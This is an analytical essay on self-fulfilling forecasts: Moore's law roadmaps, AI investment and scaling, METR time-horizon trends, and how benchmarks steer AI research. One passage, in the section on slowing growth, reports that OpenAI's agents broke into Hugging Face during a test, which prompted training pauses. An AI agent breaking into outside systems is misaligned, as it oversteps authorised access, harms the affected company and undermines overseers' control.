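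Suppose a new generation of chips needs a finer printing machine and a chemical coating that works with it, and each takes its supplier two years to develop. If the coating company expects the machine to be a year late, it has little reason to finish on time. The machine will then have no coating to work with, even if it arrives on schedule. A published date solves this problem if each supplier expects the other to meet it. A somewhat earlier or later date could have come true in the same way, if engineers were able to meet it.

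The industry published such dates in national and later international technology roadmaps. *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020) reports that Moore and his closest associates established these roadmaps because Intel could keep to Moore's law only if other companies developed the necessary materials and equipment. It also argues that Moore designed the law as a tool for driving innovation, selling chips and beating competitors. In an interview cited by Mollick, Moore said that his 1965 paper was meant to show the cheapest way to make chips, and that its wider influence surprised him. Both accounts could be partly right, since Moore may have written the paper with a modest aim and found a much bigger use for it later.

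A passage posted online under the names of Disco and van der Meulen (2009) describes how people used Moore's law. Laboratories planned by it and put in extra effort when a chip seemed likely to miss its predicted performance. Firms used it to decide whether to develop products that needed future chips, and governments offered subsidies to help companies keep up. Engineers could make up a shortfall in several ways, which Mollick lists as larger chips, finer lines, cleverer circuit design, and new materials or methods. If one of these improved too slowly, they could work harder on another.

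### How much did the forecast do?

Moore eventually agreed with the engineer Carver Mead that Moore's law had become "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy" (quoted in Bits&Chips, 2023). Both men knew the industry well, but they had spent years promoting the law, and neither could observe what chipmakers would have done without it.

One difficulty for their view is that the law kept changing. Moore's first version had a doubling every year and his second every two years, while in a popular version performance doubles every 18 months. Over 20 years, these rates give increases of about 1,000,000, 1,000 and 10,000 times respectively. People also changed which chips they counted. By the early 1980s they mostly counted memory chips, which were easier to pack densely than microprocessors. Mollick concludes that the law looks accurate because people replaced it with a new version whenever the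 industry changed. If people chose the number afterwards to fit the results, the forecast can't have steered the industry towards it.

The 1975 revision of Moore's law is evidence that expecting a yearly doubling wasn't enough to produce one. Kevin Kelly, a former editor of *Wired*, goes much further. In Mody's summary, he thinks the law is inherent in the materials, so people can do little to speed it up or perhaps even to slow it down. This seems too strong. Materials limit what chipmakers can do, but companies have to build the factories, and they would stop if nobody bought the chips.

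Belief in Moore's law helped companies coordinate, but it couldn't remove the physical limits on shrinking transistors. A line 14 nanometres wide spans only about 26 repeats of the pattern in a silicon crystal. If every doubling of the transistor count came from making lines thinner, about nine more doublings would shrink the line to a single repeat. As shrinking got harder and more expensive, fewer companies could afford to keep up, and the last edition of the international semiconductor roadmap came out in 2016.

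Old roadmaps could provide a better test than the overall trend. They set dates for many features of the manufacturing process, and engineers presumably also improved features without published dates. If the features with dates improved more regularly than similar ones without, that would be decent evidence that the roadmaps mattered. Kelly's view would be more plausible if both improved equally regularly.

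### The money behind AI

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025 and planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, an increase of 77%, according to figures that Tom's Hardware (2026) reported after their first-quarter results. Amazon and Alphabet have since raised their plans. Training compute can grow fivefold while spending rises much less, because the money also pays for running models and for ordinary cloud services, and a developer can increase the compute for its largest model by using more of its existing chips or training for longer.

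Kasy writes that scaling laws motivated this expansion of data centres because they let companies estimate how much a large investment would improve model performance. But this is a scholar's interpretation, and the curves that OpenAI used to plan GPT-4 may not have persuaded anyone to pay for a data centre. A board paper or loan application that used a scaling law to justify the size of an order would be much stronger evidence, especially if it showed what the company would have bought otherwise.

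Rising customer demand could also explain the spending. Dario Amodei said that Anthropic had planned for tenfold yearly growth but saw revenue and usage grow at an annual rate of about eightyfold in early 2026, as Clubic reported in May 2026. A company growing that fast needs more chips whatever it believes about scaling. Anthropic's forecast was also much too low, so it can't have caused most of the growth.

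Current revenue doesn't fully explain the spending, however. Reports in August 2026 put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion (Reuters, citing one source) and OpenAI's above $40 billion (The Business Times). Together, these are about a seventh of what the four big companies planned to spend in 2026. The comparison is rough, because the four companies have other customers and their buildings will last for years, but it suggests that much of the spending is a bet on future demand. Revenue explains GPT-3 and Gopher even less well, because developers trained them before there was a large market for chatbots.

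Cheaper chips explain some of the growth in compute, but probably not most of it. Suppose a dollar buys 40% more computing every year (an invented figure). If spending stayed flat, compute would grow by a factor of 2.7 in three years, and the reducible loss would fall by about 14%. To reach the top row of the first table, spending would have to grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year, or 46 over three years. Better training methods also get more out of the same compute, so loss could fall faster than this, but they wouldn't explain why companies buy so many chips.

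Investors may also have funded AI because they had money to spend and few better options. Vertesi, boyd and colleagues (2026), in *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI*, note that the technology industry had plenty of cash by 2022, after cryptocurrency and the metaverse had disappointed investors. ChatGPT then gave them a new opportunity. On this account, investors may have used a scaling law mainly to justify a decision they wanted to make anyway.

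Vertesi and colleagues also argue that people outside the industry help to create the future they discuss. From 2023, many entrepreneurs, academics and civil society groups had to present their work as contributing to AI, or as criticising it, to get funding, while funders moved towards AI for fear of being left behind. This probably shifted some money, but a researcher can add "AI" to a grant application and do the same work as before. To measure the effect, someone would have to compare the funded projects' work and compute use before and after. The claim that critics also build momentum for AI is harder to test, because public attention can lead to restrictions as well as investment.

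### Competition as a forecast

Performativity can also work through competition. A company that buys chips only because its rivals are buying them has to order data centres and power supplies years ahead, so it is acting on a forecast of what its rivals will do. MacKenzie described the same reasoning in factories. Some managers disliked mechanisation because of its costs and uncertainty, but assumed that other firms would mechanise and put them out of business if they didn't. If enough managers reason this way, they will mechanise their industry, even if most of them would have preferred not to.

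The same could happen in AI. Suppose two companies would each rather double their compute next year, but each expects the other to increase its compute fivefold and thinks falling behind would be disastrous. Both therefore increase theirs fivefold, and both forecasts come true. If each had expected the other to double its compute, both would have doubled theirs. This can happen even if neither company believes that better models will justify the cost of the extra compute.

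Installed chips tend to sustain the growth in compute, because a company that bought too many can use the spare ones for a larger training run at relatively little extra cost. A mistaken forecast of demand can therefore still produce the predicted growth in compute, though the larger model may not be good enough for customers to pay for the next expansion.

Company records could help separate the causes here too. If orders mostly jumped after a rival announced a new data centre, competition would be the better explanation. If they jumped after a successful small-scale training experiment, that would favour scaling laws, and if they followed sales, that would favour revenue. These events often happen close together, so it would take many orders to tell the causes apart.

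### Time horizons

Trends over time in what AI can do are even further from a scaling law than trends in compute. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gave 60 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

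In the January data, the horizon doubles about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. The UK's AI Security Institute later estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months, or about 128 days, for the stricter horizon at which models succeed 80% of the time. A forecast depends heavily on which doubling time it uses. The table extends a 16-hour horizon for two years, counting 40 hours as a working week.

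| Doubling time | Horizon after two years | In working weeks |
|---|---:|---:|
| 196 days | 210 hours | 5 |
| 4 months | 1,020 hours | 26 |
| 89 days | 4,700 hours | 118 |

The time horizon is a poor target for coordination compared with a chip roadmap. Suppliers of coatings and printing machines needed the same date for their products to work together, but no company's product becomes incompatible with another's because a model can do five weeks of work instead of twenty-six. The trend could still bring itself about by attracting money and researchers, but that effect would be much looser, and METR's data can't show how large it is.

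The time horizon also seems to depend on much more than training compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, but GPT-5's horizon was over three times that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released about half a year earlier. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of compute, because the models come from different companies. Still, one company's training compute can fall without a visible break in the industry-wide trend. Someone who forecasts time horizons by extending the growth in training compute could get both compute and horizons wrong, or get the horizons right for the wrong reason.

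### When growth slows

A forecast of fast growth can also lead people to slow that growth, which would make it what Merton called a suicidal prophecy. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic wrote that, if the trend continued, AI systems could do tasks in 2027 that take a person weeks. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for the industry to coordinate on the pace of progress, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that this was needed. If they act on this and growth slows, the forecast will be wrong partly because people took it seriously.

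OpenAI's pauses in 2026 were responses to incidents that had already happened, so they are weak evidence that forecasts slow AI down. During a test in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). After more incidents, it announced a wider pause in September, to last until it was confident in additional safeguards (Associated Press, September 2026). The pauses do show that a company can stop training even when it has the money and chips to continue.

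A short pause makes little difference to a steep trend. If time horizons double every four months, a two-week pause lowers the horizon on any later date by about 8%, which would be hard to see in METR's data. A six-month pause would lower it by about 65%. Even that drop might not appear if other companies continued, because the trend is based on the best models from any company.

Electricity is a harder limit. Epoch AI's ranking of September 2026 put the largest operational AI data centre, Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts. A site with 125 times the computing power and equally efficient chips would need about 118 gigawatts, roughly the output of a hundred large nuclear reactors. More efficient chips, several linked sites or longer training runs would reduce this a lot. But someone would still have to build the power plants and transmission lines first, so a fivefold forecast could fail even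 if every company believed it and had the money.

### Chips built for one method

Spending can also make a forecast about a particular method come true. Most AI chips are designed to multiply large tables of numbers, which suits today's neural networks. Suppose that method A needs 100 units of computation to reach a certain loss and uses 40% of a chip's top speed, while method B needs only 50 units but uses 5% of the chip's top speed because it suits the chip badly. A takes 250 units of time and B takes 1,000, so B looks worse even though it needs half the computation. On a chip with the same top speed that could run B at 40% of it, B would take 125 units of time, half as long as A.

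The computer scientist Sara Hooker named this problem the "hardware lottery". A company that expects A to win buys chips suited to A, and chip designers then improve those chips for their existing customers. Programmers also write better software for A. After a few years, A is the better choice for someone who has a deadline and already owns A's chips, even if B would have been better with the same investment. MacKenzie cites the economist Brian Arthur's work on technologies that start with no clear advantage and become irreversibly better in practice because people adopt them.

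A big enough improvement to B could still overcome the lock-in. On the chips in this example, B would win if it needed less than an eighth of A's computation. But researchers may give up before they find that improvement, because each experiment with B takes so long. Counting operations instead of hours would make the comparison fairer, though A would still have an advantage, because engineers will have spent years tuning it and almost no time tuning B. To find out whether A is actually better, a funder could pay to tune B and to make a small batch of chips designed for it, then compare the two methods at several sizes.

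## How benchmarks direct AI research

AI engineers mostly compare training methods using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark describes an AI system by giving it a score for some ability. If people use those scores to decide what to build, the benchmark can change the systems it describes.

### The parts of a benchmark

Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, describe a benchmark as a task taken from a larger problem, a dataset that represents the task, and a metric, usually some form of accuracy. Campolo (2025), in *State-of-the-Art*, adds the conventions that researchers built around these, such as keeping some data back for the test and having a program calculate the score. A speech recognition benchmark might have these parts:

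- Tasks: transcribe 1,000 recorded sentences.
- Scoring rule: count the percentage of words the program gets right.
- Held-out answers: keep the correct transcripts of those sentences away from the program during training, so that it can't pass by memorising them.
- Leaderboard: publish a table of programs ranked by score.

A benchmark's scoring rule determines how much each mistake counts. If a speaker says "do not take these pills with milk", one transcription program might leave out "not" and another might leave out "these". A benchmark that counts correct words gives both programs six out of seven, although only the first has reversed the advice.

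### Grants for the best score

AI's benchmark system began with a funder that no longer trusted researchers' promises. By the mid-1980s, speech recognition had a poor reputation in Washington, partly because of a scathing letter that John Pierce, a Bell Labs executive, had published in 1969. Koch and Peterson describe how Allen Sears, a programme manager at DARPA, the American military's research agency, proposed a contest in 1985. Teams would run their programs on recordings that were new to them, and the team with the most accurate program would win the grant. All the teams had to share their methods.

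DARPA held the first contest in 1987 with two entries. Carnegie Mellon University's program used hand-written rules, and the firm BBN Technologies' used a hidden Markov model, which estimates from recordings how likely each sequence of sounds and words is. The statistical program won narrowly that year and easily the next, when five more teams competed. Such models had existed since the 1960s, but John Makhoul of BBN told Koch and Peterson that linguists had derided them as "dumb engineering".

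This is good evidence that a benchmark affected decisions, because the score determined who got the money. It is weaker evidence that the contest caused the switch to statistical methods. Computers had only recently become fast enough to run these methods well, and linguists might have noticed this without a contest.

The scores also changed researchers' daily work. According to Campolo, the linguist Mark Liberman recalled that researchers resented being ranked at first, but soon tested their programs after every change. No grant depended on most of these tests. Liberman compared the repeated testing to gambling and called it addictive.

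Benchmarks have guided purchases for even longer. Campolo writes that by the 1960s computer buyers compared machines on standard problems, often by timing each on a typical job, and used the results to justify the expense. Someone could test whether governments and companies now choose AI models the same way by checking in their tender documents how often the winning bidder had the best benchmark score.

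### Getting a paper accepted

Koch and Peterson say that beating the best existing score gradually became a requirement for acceptance at the main machine learning venues, though it was not enough by itself. They also describe a change in what papers reported. Early papers often included a learning curve, which plots accuracy against the amount of training data. Later ones mostly gave a table of final scores. Take two methods with these invented results:

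| Training examples | Method A | Method B |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 88% | 70% |
| 1,000,000 | 92% | 95% |

Suppose method A is much better than method B for someone with little data, such as a doctor studying a rare disease, but B scores higher when both are trained on a benchmark's full dataset. A learning curve shows both results, while a table of final scores shows only that B wins. A researcher who needs to publish will therefore work on improving B or on collecting more data for it.

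Reviewers never strictly required a record score. A 2014 paper introduced generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones. It did not claim to beat existing methods. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, quote a reviewer who thought it "may not yet be quite strong enough" for the conference, which accepted it anyway. The paper became one of the most cited in machine learning. Lotfi and colleagues tell this story as a warning, but it also shows that reviewers could see this paper's merit.

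Koch and Peterson's account of publishing rests largely on 45 interviews with researchers, officials and executives. The interviews are good evidence of what people thought they had to do to succeed, and that belief could shape their work whether or not it was correct. Reviewers' scores for rejected papers would help show how much a new benchmark record improved a paper's chances of acceptance.

### Scores in company announcements

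Companies now present many of their results in press releases and blog posts. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) covers 231 benchmarks, collected by hand, that 11 developers highlighted when they released 139 models in 2025. Seven of the developers were American or European and four were Chinese. The dataset is called Benchmarking-Cultures-25.

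A few of these benchmarks were common, but most were rare. The most common, a set of problems from the 2025 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements. The tenth most common appeared in 24.5% and the fifteenth in 16.0%. Of all the benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) were used by only one developer, and 89 appeared in only one release. Two announcements picked at random have only about a 22% chance of both reporting an AIME score.

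Developers also disagreed about what the tests measured. The LiveCodeBench paper describes the benchmark as a test of coding, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it that way. Others classed it as a test of reasoning or of the ability to act as an agent, and xAI once used it as a sign of "cost-efficient intelligence".

General knowledge was the second most popular category, and 74.5% of announcements included at least one of its five leading benchmarks. Baack and colleagues compared their aims with the subjects they cover:

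| Benchmark | Aim | Largest subjects |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Help researchers study how to check answers that are hard to verify | Chemistry 47%, physics 43% |
| MMMU | Test college-level knowledge and reasoning with images | Engineering 26%, science 23% |
| MMLU-Pro | Make MMLU harder and more focused on reasoning | Mathematics 11%, physics 11% |
| MMLU | Measure knowledge across many subjects | Science and mathematics 33%, humanities 23% |
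| Humanity's Last Exam | Test knowledge at the limits of academic research | Mathematics 41%, biology and medicine 11% |

Two of these, MMMU and MMLU-Pro, are explicitly meant to track progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can match skilled people at most intellectual work. None of the five defines how reasoning differs from knowledge. Nothing in the dataset tested for bias or harmful behaviour, which companies usually cover in separate technical documents.

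Developers clearly use benchmarks to advertise, but this doesn't show that benchmarks steer what they build. A company could train a model however it liked, run 50 tests, and publish the ten best results. If many companies did this, it would explain the long list of benchmarks that appear only once.

Research may also influence which benchmarks get made. Mentions of tests for AI agents rose during 2025, and all 12 of the dataset's benchmarks for strategic planning came out that year. Perhaps companies had already started building agents and wanted a way to show them off. Developers are also writing more of the tests themselves. Baack and colleagues found that 36 benchmarks came wholly or partly from a company that then used them to test its own models.

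Commonly reported benchmarks are more likely to steer development, because a company can hardly leave out a score that customers expect to see. If they do, then once several rivals have started reporting a test, models should improve faster on it than on an equally hard test that nobody reports. Researchers could check this by running old and new models on both tests, but they would need models from more than a single year of announcements.

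### Training in the benchmark's format

A benchmark can also affect a model directly, through its training. Baack and colleagues distinguish training on the test questions, which is a form of cheating, from the milder practice of preparing a model for a kind of test that developers know is coming.

Suppose a popular coding benchmark gives a model a bug report and accepts any fix that passes automatic checks. A company can collect 10,000 other bug reports, write checks for each, and reward the model whenever its fix passes. Automatic checks suit reinforcement learning because the rule that scores a test can also supply the reward. The model never sees the benchmark's own questions, but it gets a lot of practice at fixing well-described bugs. It doesn't practice asking a customer what the program should have done, because an automatic check can't easily score that.

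A benchmark probably changes a model most directly when engineers add training tasks that resemble it. This is hard to document from outside because companies seldom publish their training tasks. A list of those tasks, with the dates engineers added them, would show whether new formats appeared soon after new benchmarks did. It would also show whether the engineers had simply picked the most useful skills, since fixing bugs, for example, is valuable whether or not a benchmark tests it.

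### Theories built into tests

Anyone who writes a test of "reasoning" has to decide what counts as reasoning. *The Evaluation Trap* (Kalaitzidis, 2026) argues that every benchmark therefore contains a theory of the ability it measures, and that researchers who try to raise the score commit to that theory, often without noticing. *Theory Trace Card* (2026) reaches a similar view about tests of social skills, and proposes that benchmark authors fill in a short form stating how they define the ability and which parts they test.

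Kalaitzidis describes a loop in which benchmarks change what people mean by an ability. Researchers optimise for a reasoning benchmark, come to treat success on it as reasoning, and then design the next systems and tests to match. Abilities that the benchmark can't measure drop out of the definition of reasoning. He thinks this goes beyond Goodhart's law, in which the score becomes a worse guide to an ability that stays the same.

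Kalaitzidis's main example is a 2026 proposal by Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik for AI that learns for itself from experience, as people do, instead of relying on engineers to train it. They suggest two overall tests: how many attempts the system needs to learn a new task compared with a person, and how many hours of language it needs to reach a child's level. Kalaitzidis objects that these tests measure the result but not how the system achieved it. Suppose one system learns a new game in five attempts because it trained on 10,000 similar games, and another learns it in five by adjusting to what happens as it plays. Both get the same score. To tell them apart, he would interfere with the feedback each system receives during play and check whether that system still improves.

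Kalaitzidis's point about the tests is convincing, but a company that wants a robot to learn quickly may not care how it does so. The difference matters only if the two systems behave differently in unfamiliar situations. Kalaitzidis accepts this, and says his method should be rejected if ordinary benchmarks predict behaviour in new conditions just as well, but he hasn't run that comparison. His example also can't show the loop operating, because it is a recent proposal and not a benchmark that researchers have spent years optimising for. Still, popular benchmarks don't define reasoning, so researchers could come to treat the score as the definition.

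### Which scientific problems get help

The choice of test problems could also affect other sciences, because researchers increasingly use general-purpose AI models as assistants. *How Artificial Intelligence Steers the Course of Science* (Spelda and Stritecky, 2026) treats the problems that scientists contribute to public benchmarks as performative feedback. Developers use the benchmarks to improve their models, so the models improve most in the areas the problems cover. Scientists in those areas then get better help than other scientists.

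Peer reviewers of a benchmark normally ask whether its problems are valid. Spelda and Stritecky think reviewers should also consider how the problems will steer the development of models. To keep benchmarks diverse, they suggest favouring those on which a model's score is hard to predict from existing tests. Suppose reviewers can accept either a set of chemistry problems or a set on animal behaviour. If existing tests let them predict a model's chemistry score to within 2 points, but its animal behaviour score only to within 15, the animal behaviour set adds more diversity. Scores on a badly made test are also hard to predict, so the rule works only if reviewers check validity as well.

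*EurekaBench* (2026), a benchmark for scientific discovery, shows how developers choose what a benchmark measures. Its developers asked experts with doctorates where AI could help their own research, and settled on discovering the mechanisms behind observations. They then chose important problems that scientists had partly solved, and wrote the questions from the existing findings. Graders need something to compare answers with, but this approach leaves out problems on which nobody has made progress and fields whose experts weren't consulted.

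How much the choice of benchmark problems matters depends on how far skills carry over between fields. If practice on chemistry problems improves a model at zoology almost as much as at chemistry, the choice hardly affects which sciences benefit. Developers could measure this carryover by training each copy of a model on problems from a different field, then testing every copy on all the fields.

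### When steering is the purpose

DARPA's success in directing research was intended, not a side effect. Benchmarks also help people with different theories compare results. According to Koch and Peterson, AI researchers before the late 1980s were split into rival schools that could not agree on what a good theory was, and they often relied on impressive demonstrations with toy problems. A shared test let them settle at least some of their disputes.

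The usual example of a benchmark that served science well is CASP, a contest in predicting the three-dimensional structure of proteins. Structural biologists hold it every two years and ask teams to predict structures that laboratories have worked out but not yet published, so the answers are held out. Google DeepMind entered its AlphaFold programs twice, and the second time their predictions were accurate enough that many people considered the task solved. The work earned a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

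The biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi, whom Koch and Peterson quote, thinks the problem suited DeepMind because it already had "clear objectives and metrics", which is rare in science. If he is right, CASP helped attract one of the world's best-funded AI laboratories to a problem that biologists had chosen because they cared about it. Koch and Peterson point out that AlphaFold still doesn't explain how a protein folds. That is a limitation for someone who studies folding, but a biologist designing a drug can still use the predicted structure.

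A benchmark can't produce progress where the data don't allow it. In a 2017 contest, researchers tried to predict how the lives of children in a long-running American study would turn out, and machine learning did not overcome the sparse data. This result calls for some care with a claim Campolo quotes from the statistician David Donoho, that machine learning has succeeded essentially where people used shared tests. People may be more likely to set up and maintain a test where a problem already looks solvable.

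### Deep learning without ImageNet

Koch and Peterson argue that benchmarking prepared AI for deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers. Once researchers judged methods almost entirely by accuracy, the method that gained the most accuracy from more data and computing could become dominant, even if it was wasteful and nobody could explain its answers. In 2012 a network called AlexNet won a contest on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, with an error rate more than 10 percentage points below its nearest rival's. AlexNet's design closely resembled one from 1989, but its creators made it much larger and trained it on graphics chips.

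Koch and Peterson measured what followed by searching 90,000 papers from 14 leading venues between 1993 and 2018 for five approaches to AI. Papers on deep learning multiplied from 2013, while the number on other approaches stayed roughly level. They call the result a monoculture. But these counts don't show that anyone abandoned the other approaches. If those approaches produce 1,000 papers a year while the whole field grows from 2,000 to 10,000, their share falls from half to a tenth even if all their researchers carry on as before. New researchers may have chosen deep learning simply because it worked.

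*The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* suggests that benchmarks and deep learning influenced each other. Benchmarks favored deep learning for its accuracy, and because deep networks are so hard to understand, reviewers had less besides scores to judge them by.

Deep learning would probably have won without ImageNet. Researchers had already shown that graphics chips could greatly speed up the training of neural networks, and Koch and Peterson mention similar trends on other image datasets and in language processing. But the ImageNet win probably sped up the shift to deep learning, because a large victory in a public contest was hard for skeptics to dismiss. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) reports that most machine learning researchers had not expected the win and that many considered deep networks impractical.

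Benchmarks had earlier worked against neural networks. Lotfi and colleagues recall that around 2000 a rival method, the support vector machine, scored better, and researchers moved to it. They also cite machine translation, where neural methods existed by 1997 but became competitive only around 2014. The early scores may have been accurate, since neural networks did do worse on the computers of the time. If the shift did harm, it was by leaving fewer people working on the method that later proved better.

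Comparing the same designs on different data gives some evidence of what would have happened with another benchmark. In *ImageNot* (2024), Olawale Salaudeen and Moritz Hardt built a dataset about as large as ImageNet, but with different categories and noisier labels. The main network designs that researchers had developed for ImageNet ranked in the same order on it, so the same designs would probably have come out ahead on another large image benchmark. But the experiment could include only existing designs, so it can't show whether ImageNet discouraged researchers from developing other kinds of systems. Nor does it show what researchers would have done without a large shared benchmark.

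On the evidence so far, AI benchmarks are at least effectively performative. Researchers, funders and companies all use them, and the scores have determined who got grants and influenced which papers people wrote. It is unclear how much they have changed the direction of the whole field. A funding agency could measure part of this effect by taking 20 proposed benchmarks of similar quality, funding ten at random, and counting how many researchers were working on each benchmark's problem five years later.

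## Whether aiming at a benchmark makes its scores more or less accurate

A benchmark isn't a theory, but people who rely on its scores usually assume at least three things:

- A system's score carries over to new tasks of the same kind.
- The ranking of systems carries over too.
- The ability in the benchmark's name is a single thing, which a system can have more or less of.

Aiming at a benchmark is Barnesian performativity if it makes these assumptions truer, and counterperformativity if it makes them less true. A rising score alone doesn't establish either. Suppose a model scores 60% on a benchmark and 55% on new tasks of the same kind. Its developer trains the next model with the benchmark in mind, and it scores 80%. If the new model gets 79% on new tasks, the gap has shrunk from 5 points to 1, so the benchmark has become a better guide. If it gets 60%, the gap has grown to 20 points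 and the benchmark is a worse guide, even though the new model is better than the old one.

### What the name on a test promises

A test's construct validity is the degree to which it measures the ability it is said to measure. Bean, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences. Roughly half tested something abstract, such as reasoning or harmlessness, without a clear and uncontested definition of it. About 38% reused material from existing benchmarks or exams, which makes models more likely to have already seen the questions.

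Only 16% used statistical tests to compare models. Suppose two models answer 500 questions and score 80% and 82%. The second model got ten more questions right, but each score has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points, so the difference may be due to chance.

These are mostly faults in the benchmarks' design. A test with no clear definition of reasoning was a poor measure of reasoning before anyone tried to score well on it, so the review can't show how aiming at the tests affected the accuracy of their scores.

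Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, treat validity as a property of the conclusion drawn from a score, not of the test. Concluding that a model would do equally well on more questions from the same source requires that the model be independent of the test questions, that the questions be a random sample, and that there be enough of them. Concluding that the model has the tested ability in general also requires that the result hold on other tests and that the questions represent the ability properly. Of these conditions, aiming at a benchmark most directly threatens the model's independence, because developers adjust their models in response to their scores. The obvious way to check for this is to test the models on newly written questions.

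### ImageNet with new pictures

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two popular image collections, after researchers had competed on both for almost a decade. For ImageNet, they collected photographs uploaded to Flickr at around the same time as the originals and paid online workers to check the labels, as had been done for the original set. The new ImageNet test set had 10,000 images, enough to measure a model's accuracy to within about one percentage point.

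| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Every model did worse on the new images, typically by 11 to 14 points, but the ranking hardly changed. Later models lost slightly less than earlier ones. Between AlexNet and PNASNet, accuracy rose by 26.4 points on the old images and 28.2 on the new ones. If the drop came from researchers tuning their models to the old test images, later models should have lost more, because they came after more years of tuning. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably a little harder. When they kept only the easiest of their candidate images, they got the original accuracies back almost exactly.

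The finding about later models depends on counting correct answers rather than mistakes. On the new images, AlexNet made 29% more mistakes, while PNASNet, a later model, made 63% more. The stable ranking is the stronger result because it is the same whether one counts correct answers or mistakes.

Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which model is better but not about how accurate a model will be elsewhere, which seems right. They add that rankings are enough to track engineering progress. This is probably the best reply to people who think a flawed benchmark can't measure progress at all.

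About 20% of ImageNet pictures have several plausible labels, though the benchmark accepts only one. When researchers had experts add all the correct labels, the models kept their ranking but the gaps between them shrank. If a photograph shows a computer on a desk and the official label is "desk", a model can gain points by learning which object the original labelers tended to name, but this doesn't help anyone who wants to know what is in the picture. Some of the later progress on ImageNet probably came from this kind of learning, which would be a mild case of counterperformativity.

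None of this shows that aiming at ImageNet made its rankings *more* reliable, because they may have been just as reliable in 2010, before most of the competition.

### New arithmetic problems

GSM8K is a set of arithmetic word problems that OpenAI released in 2021, and developers of language models soon adopted it as a standard test of reasoning. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write 1,205 new problems as similar as possible to those in GSM8K. They then checked that the new problems were no harder. When people saw four old problems and a new one, they picked out the new one 22% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones.

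Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems. Almost every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on them, while the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did about equally well on both sets. Models that gave a higher probability to the exact wording of the old problems tended to drop more, which suggests they had partly memorised those problems. The correlation was only moderate (an r² of 0.36), so memorising probably isn't the whole explanation.

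A ranking can change if some models' scores drop more than others' on new problems. If one model scores 80% on the old problems and 74% on the new ones, while another scores 77% on both, ranking them by the old problems puts the wrong model first. On ImageNet, all the models lost a similar amount, so their order rarely changed.

Even so, the models with inflated scores could do arithmetic. Phi-2 did 6% worse on the new problems but still solved over half of them, about as many as a model with more than 25 times as many parameters.

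Zhang and colleagues gave two possible reasons why the leading models showed no drop. The developers may have been more careful to remove test questions from the training data, or the models may have been good enough to solve the new problems whether or not they had seen the old ones. They lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. If they are right, a leak distorts scores most while a test is still hard, which is also when people pay most attention to them.

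Recent disputes about benchmarks involve several problems, and only some of them result from the benchmark being used. Developers may aim at the test, or the answers may leak into the training data. But faulty questions and testers' choices about how to measure can also affect the scores, even if no developer has tried to raise them.

### Aiming at the test

Chatbot Arena is a website where people ask a question, see answers from two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into a score for each chatbot. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site let some companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4.

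Picking the best of many scores inflates the result even if the versions are identical. To show this, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between the two copies. Each score had a margin of error of about ±21 points, so the best of 27 identical copies would score about 21 points too high on average. This inflation should shrink if the published version keeps collecting votes, because the luck in its early votes won't carry over to later ones.

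A company can get a more lasting advantage by training on the Arena's questions. Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model on different mixtures of data, keeping the amount of training the same. When the share of Arena data rose from zero to 70%, the win rate on a test built from Arena questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model gained little on other tasks.

This experiment is some of the clearest evidence of what aiming at a benchmark does, because it compares models trained with and without the benchmark's data. The model trained on Arena data was better at answering the kind of question people ask there, so its score still carried over to new tasks of that kind. But the score became a worse guide to the model's general quality, which is what most readers of the leaderboard want to know. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose own models compete on the site, but this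 matters less for the experiment than for their complaints about how the site treats different companies.

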